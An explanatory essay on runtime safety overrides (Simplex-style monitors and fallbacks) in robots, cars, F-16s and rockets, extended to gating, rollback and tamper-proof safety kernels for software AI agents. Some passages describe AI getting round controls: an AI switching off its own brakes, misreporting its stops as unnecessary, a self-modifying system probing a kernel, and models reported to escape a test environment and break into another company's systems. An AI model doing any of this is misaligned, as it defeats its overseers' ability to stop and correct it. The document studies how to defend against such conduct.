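Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when the fleet was smaller.

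The update should help in the next power cut, but with fewer requests from the car, people also have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls instead for federal rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). That seems the more general solution, because Waymo may not have an update for the next emergency.

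A rule that cars must always stay where they are after a problem would have spared the pedestrian in 2023, but it would have made the 2025 congestion worse. Stopping is still usually the better default. NHTSA (2024) reviewed cases of immobilised Cruise cars and found that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped, and that none had led to a crash or an injury.

### Checking a way out before every step

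An ordinary Simplex design needs a backup that engineers have verified for every state the AI may reach. For a machine that moves among other vehicles, such a backup can be very hard to build. Black-Box Simplex does without one. It requires a fresh escape plan before each step and keeps the last plan that passed a check. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The AI proposes its next command.
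2. A backup planner, which may also be unverified, writes a sequence that starts with that command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor works out what would happen if the machine followed the sequence and then repeated its last command for ever.
4. If the machine would always obey the safety rules, the monitor stores the new sequence in place of the old one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old one.
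5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

The vehicle is 8 m from a wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s. It can speed up or brake at 1 m/s² and gets a new command every half second. The AI's command is to accelerate. The planner produces a plan to accelerate for half a second, brake for three and a half, and then stand still. The vehicle would stop 0.25 m short of the wall, so the monitor stores the plan and the vehicle accelerates.

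Half a second later, the AI proposes accelerating again. That would put the vehicle 4.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, when it would need 8 m to stop, so no recovery plan can pass the monitor's check. The monitor keeps the rest of the old plan, which is to brake and then stand still. It would do the same if the planner crashed or proposed nonsense.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe sequence of commands, such as standing still. After it carries out the first command, the remaining commands are safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces them only with another sequence that has passed its check. The machine therefore has a safe plan at every step, whatever the AI and the planner do. Engineers have to supply one safe sequence for the starting state and a correct monitor with an accurate model, but they don't need a backup verified for every situation.

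This theorem doesn't cover how often the AI gets to act, so Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second theorem, about usefulness. By that theorem, the AI keeps control throughout if it proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the planner always finds a recovery when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

They tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The planner used neural networks that compress an existing collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. The monitor had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

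| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on much longer detours than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

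The checks take a lot of computing. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If one laptop simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of each flight in the two seconds between decisions, which is probably too little for a manoeuvre of this size.

In another test, robots had to cross a circle without touching. With seven robots, the planner once proposed paths that crossed, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In larger groups, one robot in danger forced all of them back onto the stored plan. The robots would move outwards, the planner would regain control, and they would meet again and retreat. With 13 robots, none reached its target.

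Sheikhi and colleagues then let the monitor switch robots back to the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan passed. In this version, an average of 94% of robots arrived when there were 13, and 59% when there were 16. Each robot follows one complete plan or the other, so the two plans' commands can't cancel out as they can when steering commands are averaged.

This test also shows how much the safety of a fallback state depends on the simulation's rules. The monitor counted a plan as permanently safe if the robots ended up moving in straight lines that would never cross. Such a plan is safe on an endless plane, but in a warehouse the robots would hit the walls, which the rules didn't include.

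### Robots with several overrides

A real robot has several components that can fail, and different rules may need different fallbacks. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives each untrusted component its own backup and monitor. It is a programming language and a set of tools that generate the monitors automatically.

Their example is a drone patrolling a city. One module keeps its planned route clear of buildings, another keeps the drone close enough to that route, and a third makes sure it lands before the battery runs out. Each module's monitor runs at a fixed interval and looks two intervals ahead. If any possible commands could break the module's rule in that time, the backup takes over, which should leave it time to act at least once before it is too late. The monitor returns control when the drone is in a smaller, safer region, from which no commands could break the rule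 within two intervals.

For the battery, the backup is a landing routine. Suppose landing from the drone's greatest height uses at most 10% of the charge, and the most wasteful flying possible uses 4% in two intervals. The monitor would then switch to this routine when the charge falls below 14%, and return control only when the charge is above 85%.

Desai and colleagues prove that if each module meets its conditions and no two modules control the same output, all the rules hold at the same time. They leave open the problem that when one module switches to its backup, another may have to switch as well. For example, the landing routine might need the slower, more precise flight controller to follow its path.

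On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted flight controller, which could crash the drone, 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with SOTER. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backups prevented 109 potential failures, and the untrusted components were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, each time because the computer didn't run the backup soon enough after the monitor had correctly switched to it. Desai and colleagues think an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. The simulations were also fairly easy in that there was no wind and the drone knew the position of every obstacle.

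### Starting again after a stop

Most of these systems return control once the machine is out of immediate danger. Black-Box Simplex does so as soon as one of the AI's proposals leads to a plan that passes. SOTER's flight module returns control when the drone is far enough from obstacles, and Auto GCAS when the aircraft is going to clear the ground, even if the pilot is still unconscious. None of these three checks whether the cause of the takeover has gone, so if the cause was a fault in the AI, the override will probably have to take over again. SOTER's battery module is an exception because it returns control at 85% charge, which is direct evidence that the problem has been fixed.

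People deciding whether to restart a system also need good evidence. Koopman reports that Cruise first classed the October collision as minor, although its remote staff had seen and heard it. The company raised it to a major incident only after two hours. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise kept its other cars on the road, partly because the chief executive considered the event extremely rare. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The car in the collision had stayed where it was at the request of the emergency crews, but other cars with the same fault kept driving for three weeks.

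Unlike shutdown, correction requires someone to know what went wrong. Someone at Cruise had to find and change the faulty rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over. Waymo's cars needed to be told that the power was out. Remote workers confirmed this junction by junction, and the update was meant to provide the same information to the whole fleet.

The warehouse operator faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Once the kneeling worker has left, the robot's belief that the dock is empty is true again, and releasing the stop button would be safe for this trip. But the camera software still can't see people who kneel behind crates. Before the robot returns to normal work, engineers should at least run the repaired software on the recording from this trip and check that it detects the worker. That would test only one worker in one position, so they would also need recordings of other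 people behind other obstacles. Until the software passes, the robot could work in an area that people can't enter.

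## Whether the override acts in time and stays switched on

An override with the right rule and a safe fallback state still fails if it acts too late or if someone has switched it off. But a monitor that acts early enough to catch every danger will also interrupt people when nothing is wrong, and people tend to disable a device that keeps interrupting them. The engineers who built Auto GCAS for the F-16 designed much of it around this problem.

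### Finding the last safe moment

Auto GCAS has a single recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system predicts a crash using navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital map of the terrain. It works out the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with the height of the ground plus a buffer. The pilot keeps control until the path touches the buffer, and then the recovery begins.

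Suppose an F-16 is diving at 60 degrees and 200 m/s with its wings already level. Gravity cancels about 1 g of a pull of about 5 g, which leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc with a radius of 200²/(4 × 9.8), or about 1,020 m, and descends half that distance, 510 m, before it is level. The recovery therefore has to start at least 510 m above the ground, and each second of delay uses up another 173 m. At 300 m/s, the aircraft would lose about 1,150 m during the recovery.

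Starting the recovery much earlier would be safe, but it would interrupt fighter pilots, who often dive towards the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe how engineers decided what counts as too early by measuring the "time available", the number of seconds the system could wait before the recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was.

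Under the resulting criterion, an automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the example, the recovery therefore has to start between 510 m and 770 m above the ground, a band of about 260 m. Below that band the aircraft can't pull up in time, and above it the recovery would count as a nuisance. The buffer has to fit inside the band and still cover errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path, much as the monitor in the wall example needed extra room because it checked only every half second.

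### The rescue of May 2016 and the record since

The student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. As the aircraft fell, a recorded voice in the cockpit warned about the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed orders to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. None of this helped, because only the unconscious pilot could act on it. Fighter Sweep reports that the automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot came round during the recovery and pulled harder.

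The instructor understood the danger and gave the right order three times, but the order depended on the pilot to understand it and carry it out. Auto GCAS needed nothing from the pilot. An order to an AI has the same weakness as the instructor's if it depends on the AI to do both.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals as minimums while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two of its aircraft types.

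Three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were representative of real ones, a true failure rate above about 0.18% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

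But those tests counted recoveries that took place, so we can infer little from the figure about how often the system might stay inactive when a pilot needs it. The count of saves likewise leaves out any crash that the system should have prevented. Some crashes are also outside the system's purpose. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) describes an F-16C that partially lost power, and a manoeuvre meant for an undamaged aircraft may be of little use in such a case. Other pilots don't have the system yet. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to fit the system sooner, and the two sides have been testing new flight-control software since July (自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026).

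### How false alarms lead to missed detections

A monitor can intervene when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to intervene when there is (a missed detection). Making the monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

Accepting many false alarms could make Auto GCAS less safe, even though a missed detection can kill the pilot and a false alarm may only spoil a training run. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when there is no risk of collision, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection when they did need it.

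Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensitive version would catch 99% of dangers but cause a false fly-up every 200 flying hours on average, while a less sensitive version would catch 95% but cause one only every 20,000 hours. If a pilot flies 1,000 hours and switches the system off for good after the first false fly-up, the sensitive version would be on for only about 20% of that time and so protect against about 20% of dangers. The less sensitive version would be on for more than 97% of the time and protect against about 93%.

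How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. If the doors keep reopening, passengers can take the stairs, and they usually can't turn the sensor off.

The risk that pilots would turn Auto GCAS off helps explain why its requirements rank preventing collisions last. Auto GCAS must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which guards against a particularly bad false alarm. If the navigation system were wrong about which way was up, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers accepted that Auto GCAS would miss some real dangers during such a failure, because acting on false data could be worse.

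They also tried to make the system easy to trust. Pilots learn to do the same roll and pull themselves, so it doesn't surprise them. Test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98% reliable. Hobbs and colleagues write that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, and lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car had two systems capable of emergency braking, but one was off and the other had strict limits.

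The car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted system that could brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. ASTM's aviation standard deals with the second problem by requiring a switch that always passes on commands from exactly one source.

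Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid build-up of braking. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for a way around it, or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the second began.

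After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to make the crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification keeps changing, and the software never predicts that she will cross the car's path |
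| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

A rough calculation from these speeds puts the car about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had reached full strength at once. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly. Under the software's limits on braking, it would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. The late recognition and the limits on braking therefore seem to have mattered more than the one-second delay.

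Volvo simulated what its own system would have done in 20 versions of the woman's movements. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the simulated impacts were still much slower than the actual 39 mph.

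Uber relied on the operator to act in emergencies. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

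Uber had weakened the automatic braking because it assumed a person would step in, and had put that person in a job where attention tends to lapse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving, and changed that software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

The override for a rocket is a flight termination system, which usually uses explosive charges to tear open the propellant tanks if the rocket strays, so that it breaks up before it can reach people. Engineers normally give the system its own batteries and tracking equipment, because a fault in the rocket's main power or guidance could otherwise disable it too. The system has no release condition for returning control, because it destroys the rocket.

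O'Callaghan writes in the magazine *Aerospace America* that these systems traditionally relied on a safety officer on the ground to watch the rocket and send the command. A NASA official estimates that a person takes three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard computer takes milliseconds. The computer can also keep checking the rocket beyond the view of ground stations. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with an autonomous system in 2017.

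People have made both kinds of mistake with these systems. In 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer says China chose not to use the rocket's termination system for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron after losing contact with it. The company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment.

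An automatic system removes the hesitation, but the destruct command still has to work. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course on its first full test flight. The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2023) says the autonomous system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay". SpaceX's statement, reproduced by Tesla Oracle, says all the detonators fired as expected. O'Callaghan puts the delay at 40 seconds, during which the rocket tumbled in one piece, while Fortune (2023) reports Elon Musk's figure of nearly a minute.

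The monitor and the command had worked, and the charges went off, but they did not break up Starship promptly. Musk said the system needed a much longer detonating cord. An outside engineer suggested that the most powerful rocket ever to fly needed a bigger explosion. The delay hurt nobody because Starship was over the sea, but it would have been far more dangerous near the launch site. Similarly, SOTER's simulated drones crashed when the monitor switched correctly but the backup ran too late. A test that ends when the monitor sends its command can't reveal either problem.

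According to the FAA's letter, SpaceX's investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX said that it had "enhanced and requalified" the system, but did not explain what it had changed. AmericaSpace's *SpaceX Achieves Successful First Stage Burn, Starship Separation in IFT-2 Test Flight* (2023) reports that the system issued another destruct command on the next flight, in November 2023. To judge whether the correction worked, we need to know how quickly the vehicle broke up after that command, since the system had issued a destruct command in April too.

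### Who may switch the override off

The designers of Auto GCAS required that pilots be able to interrupt a recovery and turn the whole system off. Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which has smaller buffers for flying very low and gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off was important in winning pilots' trust.

This arrangement makes sense for a pilot, who often has information that the system lacks, such as the reason for a low pass, and who will probably die if switching it off is a mistake. A pilot who passes out, which is the most obvious danger, can't switch the system off. But a disoriented pilot who is diving and feels sure of being in a climb could interrupt a recovery that would have saved the aircraft. The designers accepted that risk, presumably because a system that pilots distrusted would have saved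 fewer of them.

An AI can't have the same right. The robot that believes the dock is empty would treat every stop as a false alarm, so if it could switch off the brakes, it would do so on the trips when the worker needed them.

An AI that replaces a pilot as primary controller should not inherit the pilot's authority over a ground-collision system. That authority has to stay with people, on board or on the ground. This already matters in aviation. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 interceptions of a live target in the X-62A, a test aircraft that Army Recognition describes as a heavily modified two-seat F-16D.

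If the AI can't switch off the override, designers have one less reason to wait until the last 1.5 seconds. Early recoveries don't annoy software, so the override could act sooner if the lost flying time was acceptable. But false alarms would still annoy the people who own and supervise the machine, and they could still disable the override. In Tempe, people arranged for Volvo's braking to switch off for ordinary engineering reasons. An AI could add to the pressure to disable an override by reporting, sincerely but wrongly, that most of its stops were unnecessary, and its supervisors might believe it.

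Auto GCAS lets the pilot start a recovery manually, and an AI could likewise be allowed to trigger its own backup. This power is much safer to share with an AI than the pilot's others. An AI that used it too often would mainly waste time, as long as the fallback state was safe. Pulling over was not a safe fallback for the Cruise car that had a pedestrian underneath it.

Someone must still be able to disable a faulty override, as the crew of Lion Air flight 610 needed to when MCAS kept pushing the nose down. For an AI, designers could ensure that disabling the monitor also takes control away from the AI. In the Tempe car, turning on Uber's software instead turned off Volvo's automatic braking. If the software had been allowed to drive on public roads only while a separate braking system was working, Uber would have had to solve the radar and brake-module problems first, or test the car somewhere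 without pedestrians.

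## How far the method carries over to AI agents that work in software

An AI agent that works in software acts by running commands, calling other programs and using accounts. It can do things that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or paying the wrong supplier, although it has no braking distance to calculate. Most parts of the Simplex architecture have a counterpart for such an agent. The difficult parts are the description of what counts as safe and the backup that can restore safety.

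### Moving a company's database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its order database to a new server. The agent has to copy the old orders, connect the website and the invoicing program to the new server, and eventually delete the old database. It has accounts on both servers, a budget for renting machines, and an email address for warning customers about interruptions.

| Part of the design | Warehouse robot | Agent moving the database |
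|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and obstacles | Which server holds which orders, which programs use it, what jobs are running, and what the agent has spent and sent |
| Action | A command to the motors | A database command, a change of settings, a payment or an email |
| Actuator | Motors and brakes | The accounts, keys and connections through which commands take effect |
| Recoverable region | The robot can still brake in time | A recovery program can still restore a working database in time, with every order |
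| Backup controller | Braking circuit | The recovery program |
| Fallback state | Standing still | All programs using the old server, no orders missing and the agent locked out |

Parts of this state are easier to measure than a robot's. A server can count its orders exactly, whereas a laser scanner can only mark out where a worker might be. But the state is also spread across more places. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may change files, a database, settings and a web service, each of which has its own record of earlier versions or none at all.

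*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates these changes to the world from the agent's beliefs and accumulated information. Engineers can always return the agent's beliefs to an earlier point by removing the later part of its record, but this doesn't restore a deleted order.

The recoverable region depends on time, as it did for the vehicle approaching a wall. Suppose customers place 200 orders a minute, and the company can tolerate at most 15 minutes without taking orders. Once the website switches to the new server, the old one no longer receives orders. To switch back, the recovery program pauses ordering, copies the missing orders to the old server at 1,000 a minute, and spends 5 minutes reconnecting everything. If the switch happened *t* minutes ago, going back takes *t*/5 + 5 minutes, so the company can stay within its 15-minute limit only if *t* is at most 50.

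A monitor that checks every 20 minutes would have to act at the 40-minute check, because by the 60-minute check, switching back to the old server would take 17 minutes. A better design would copy each new order to the old server. That server would then always be up to date, and the company could switch back to it for as long as it existed.

Deleting the old database is different, because a single command takes the company out of the recoverable region. The vehicle's speed could change only gradually, so its monitor could track the shrinking margin. For the deletion, the monitor has to check the command before it runs. A full backup would make the deletion reversible, but restoring 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, far longer than the company can wait.

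### What a gate can enforce exactly

Engineers can put a gate between the agent and everything it acts on. For some rules, the gate needs only the proposed command and records that the agent can't alter:

- **Permissions.** The agent's account can read orders on the old server but can't change them. The server checks this for every command.
- **Deletion.** The gate refuses to delete the old database for 30 days after the switch, and then only does so with a person's approval.
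- **Network access.** The agent's computer can connect to the two database servers and the gate, and to nothing else.
- **Spending.** The gate refuses any purchase that could take the total above €500.

An agent that wrongly believes the old database is an unused duplicate might propose to delete it, just as the warehouse robot proposed to drive onto a dock it believed was empty. The server refuses the command whatever the agent believes. As with a physical override, this works only if the agent has no other way to delete the database, such as an administrator's password. The rule must also hold however many commands the agent tries.

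The spending rule needs careful enforcement. If the agent has spent €420 of its €500 budget and wants to rent a machine for €4 an hour, the gate can approve at most 20 hours. The gate must also end the rental itself, or the bill would keep growing after someone had stopped the agent. If several helper agents share the budget, the gate must reserve the money before it approves each purchase. Otherwise, two helpers could each see €80 left and both spend it.

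*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format for declaring which of an agent's actions can be undone. A program then classifies each proposed action from these declarations and the action's details, without using an AI model. Writing and reviewing the declarations still takes judgment, since the program can apply a declaration exactly as written even if the person who wrote it misunderstood what the action does.

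### What nobody can write as a complete rule

Suppose the number 3 marks a cancelled order in the old database but an order ready for shipping in the new one. The agent copies four million orders without changing any values. It has permission, the totals match, and it spends almost nothing. The next morning, the warehouse starts shipping orders that customers had cancelled.

An engineer who thought of this mistake could easily write a check for it, but would also have to think of dates in different time zones, prices with and without tax, and every other way a correct copy can have the wrong meaning. The gate can likewise limit how many emails the agent sends and to whom, but it can't decide by a fixed rule whether an email will mislead its readers.

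In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this the specification bottleneck. Even a physical instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, including language models. A language model can suggest a formal version of the instruction, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a well-formed formula may still leave out an important exception.

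*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason why Simplex is hard to apply to these agents: their failures come from unreliable reasoning, not from broken hardware or explicit errors of logic. This objection seems weaker, because a Simplex monitor doesn't depend on why the primary controller went wrong, and Sha's examples included a confused patient with a morphine pump.

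*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of protection is enough, because nobody can list, before an agent goes into service, all the ways it might fail. Wan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require such a list, because it covers any proposal the AI could make. Engineers must still define which outcomes are unsafe. For a pallet carrier, collisions account for many of these outcomes, but an agent with access to a company's records and email can do harm in many more ways. The argument for several layers is therefore strongest where the danger depends on what the data mean.

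### Why stopping halfway can do damage

A database can usually clean up after an interrupted command. It groups changes into transactions, and if the power fails during one, it discards the unfinished changes when it restarts. But this protection covers only that database, so it doesn't extend to a task involving two servers, a website and an invoicing program.

Suppose the agent has connected the website to the new server but has not yet moved the invoicing program. Someone sees a problem and cuts the agent's power. The website and the invoicing program keep running, and every minute the website takes another 200 orders that the invoicing program can't access. After an hour there are 12,000. Stopping the agent has not put the company in a fallback state, much as stopping a car in the middle of an intersection may not make it safe.

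In a better stop, the gate first refuses any further commands from the agent. The recovery program then checks how far the move has gone and returns the company to the old server. It needs its own account, since a gate that blocked every command would also block the repair. Engineers also have to test the recovery program from each point where someone might stop the agent.

The recovery program also has to avoid undoing other people's work. If an employee corrects a customer's address on the new server during the move, restoring yesterday's backup would erase the correction. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier that is attached to every change it makes, so that an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, can reverse only that task's changes. Identifiers for helpers would nest inside the main task's identifier. The paper leaves open how much to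 reverse at once, and when to let an agent repair its own unfinished work instead. Letting it do so would make the recovery depend on the agent's beliefs again.

### Preparing to undo an action

*CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to have three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and contents. Without that step, an undo would often be impossible because the action destroys the information needed to reverse it.

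Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing someone outside the company or making a payment. *CoAgent* holds these back until every agent ahead in its order has committed its work. *Atomix* (2026) similarly separates running a tool from making its effects permanent. In its travel-booking example, the agent can release a held flight for a refund and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email, so the email has to wait. *Atomix* has a working implementation, tested on recovery from faults, but it doesn't check whether an action makes sense or guarantee that each effect happens exactly once if the system crashes.

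Undoing file changes can be very fast. *Cordon* (2026) measured a median undo time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. The trials replayed fixed sequences of failed actions without calling a language model, so they tested the undo mechanism but not the ability to recognise when an undo is needed.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of the agent's tool calls. After a failure, it works backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each call, such as cancelling a booking. If it can't find a compensating action, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. This default is risky because actions with no known compensating action include irreversible ones. A cautious gate would treat such a tool as having side effects and require approval before it ran.

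These designs are ahead of most systems in use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and remember earlier work, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds the widest gap between its design and current systems in undoing actions. It proposes that a policy authorising an action also authorise the compensating action, so that the recovery program doesn't have to wait for permission in an emergency.

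### A gate outside the agent's process

Many current safeguards run in the same process as the agent, meaning within the same running program. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that the agent may be able to reach any safeguard placed there. They built a separate program, the kernel, to authorise the agent's actions, and set four requirements for it:

1. The kernel runs in its own process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
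2. Every consequential action has to pass through the kernel before it takes effect.
3. If the kernel is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the action doesn't happen. The agent also won't start without the kernel.
4. Each permitted action leaves a signed record that outsiders can check, using a key that the kernel doesn't hold.

Under the third requirement, disabling the kernel also disables the agent. Similarly, a car could be designed to drive itself only when a separate braking system is working.

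Dobrin and Chmiel used one proof tool on a logical model of the gate and another on part of the program itself, a function that decides whether a request may proceed when the kernel has been failing to respond. The function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, and the second tool proved that it gives the intended answer for all of them. This proof is useful because it applies to the code that actually runs, but it doesn't show that the company's rules are right or that the agent has no other route to its tools.

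They also tested the kernel on a self-modifying AI system made to look for a way past it. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, 704 targeted the protected core, and the kernel refused all of those. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused a further 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, no attack got through.

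Dobrin and Chmiel got good results against the kinds of attack they tried, but they say this doesn't rule out that other kinds would work. They assumed that the attacker couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of a program that supplies the kernel's rules. They also didn't confirm that permitted changes took lasting effect. They work for the company that makes the kernel and described the AI system in an earlier paper, so tests by outsiders would be valuable.

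The kill switch works well for stopping an agent nobody trusts, but it isn't a backup controller. If someone used it when the database was half moved, it would correctly block everything the agent proposed but leave the invoicing program connected to the wrong server.

### Adapting Simplex to foundation models

Zheng and colleagues propose a version of Simplex for vehicles and other machines that use foundation models. Their monitor would check both whether the model's actions are safe and whether the conditions for trusting the model still hold. It could block or change a single action without taking over completely. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't report a test of the whole design. They warn that if the vision system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, reasoning from that description can be formally correct and still wrong about what is on the street.

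In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) built a system for engineering and operations that applies Simplex across a hierarchy of agents. Learned models propose actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and no expected benefit can outweigh a violation. A trusted physics program or a similar validated method then makes the final decision. Language models translate people's instructions and help them review the evidence, but make no consequential decisions.

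In one test, the system prepared simulations of air flowing around aircraft shapes it had not seen before. The share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. The rules layer also accounted for 13 percentage points of a separate quality measure. These results show agents can be useful under such checks, but they don't measure how often the checks would stop a dangerous action. Some mechanisms for controlling a nuclear reactor, the group's most demanding application, are still research targets.

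GURU's approach needs something trustworthy to make the final decision. Aircraft and reactors obey physical laws that engineers have studied for decades, but nothing equivalent can establish what an order status means in one company's database unless somebody there has written it down correctly.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is closer to the database example. It puts a gate in front of changes that agents propose to a company's cloud systems. The gate can guarantee that no change runs without approval, but the approval can still be wrong. The judgment about whether a change is sensible is probabilistic and depends on calibration, meaning how well the stated confidence matches the actual error rate.

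*ADMITBench* (2026) uses the same separation to test language models that give advice on industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator reports the first requirement that the action fails. The paper states that this does not give the benchmark the formal guarantees of a verified runtime-assurance system. The same caution applies to any software product described as Simplex-based that lacks a verified monitor or a tested recovery program.

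### Who can order a stop

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new procedure for stopping its models. Automated alerts call researchers and security engineers when a monitor detects dangerous or misaligned actions. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

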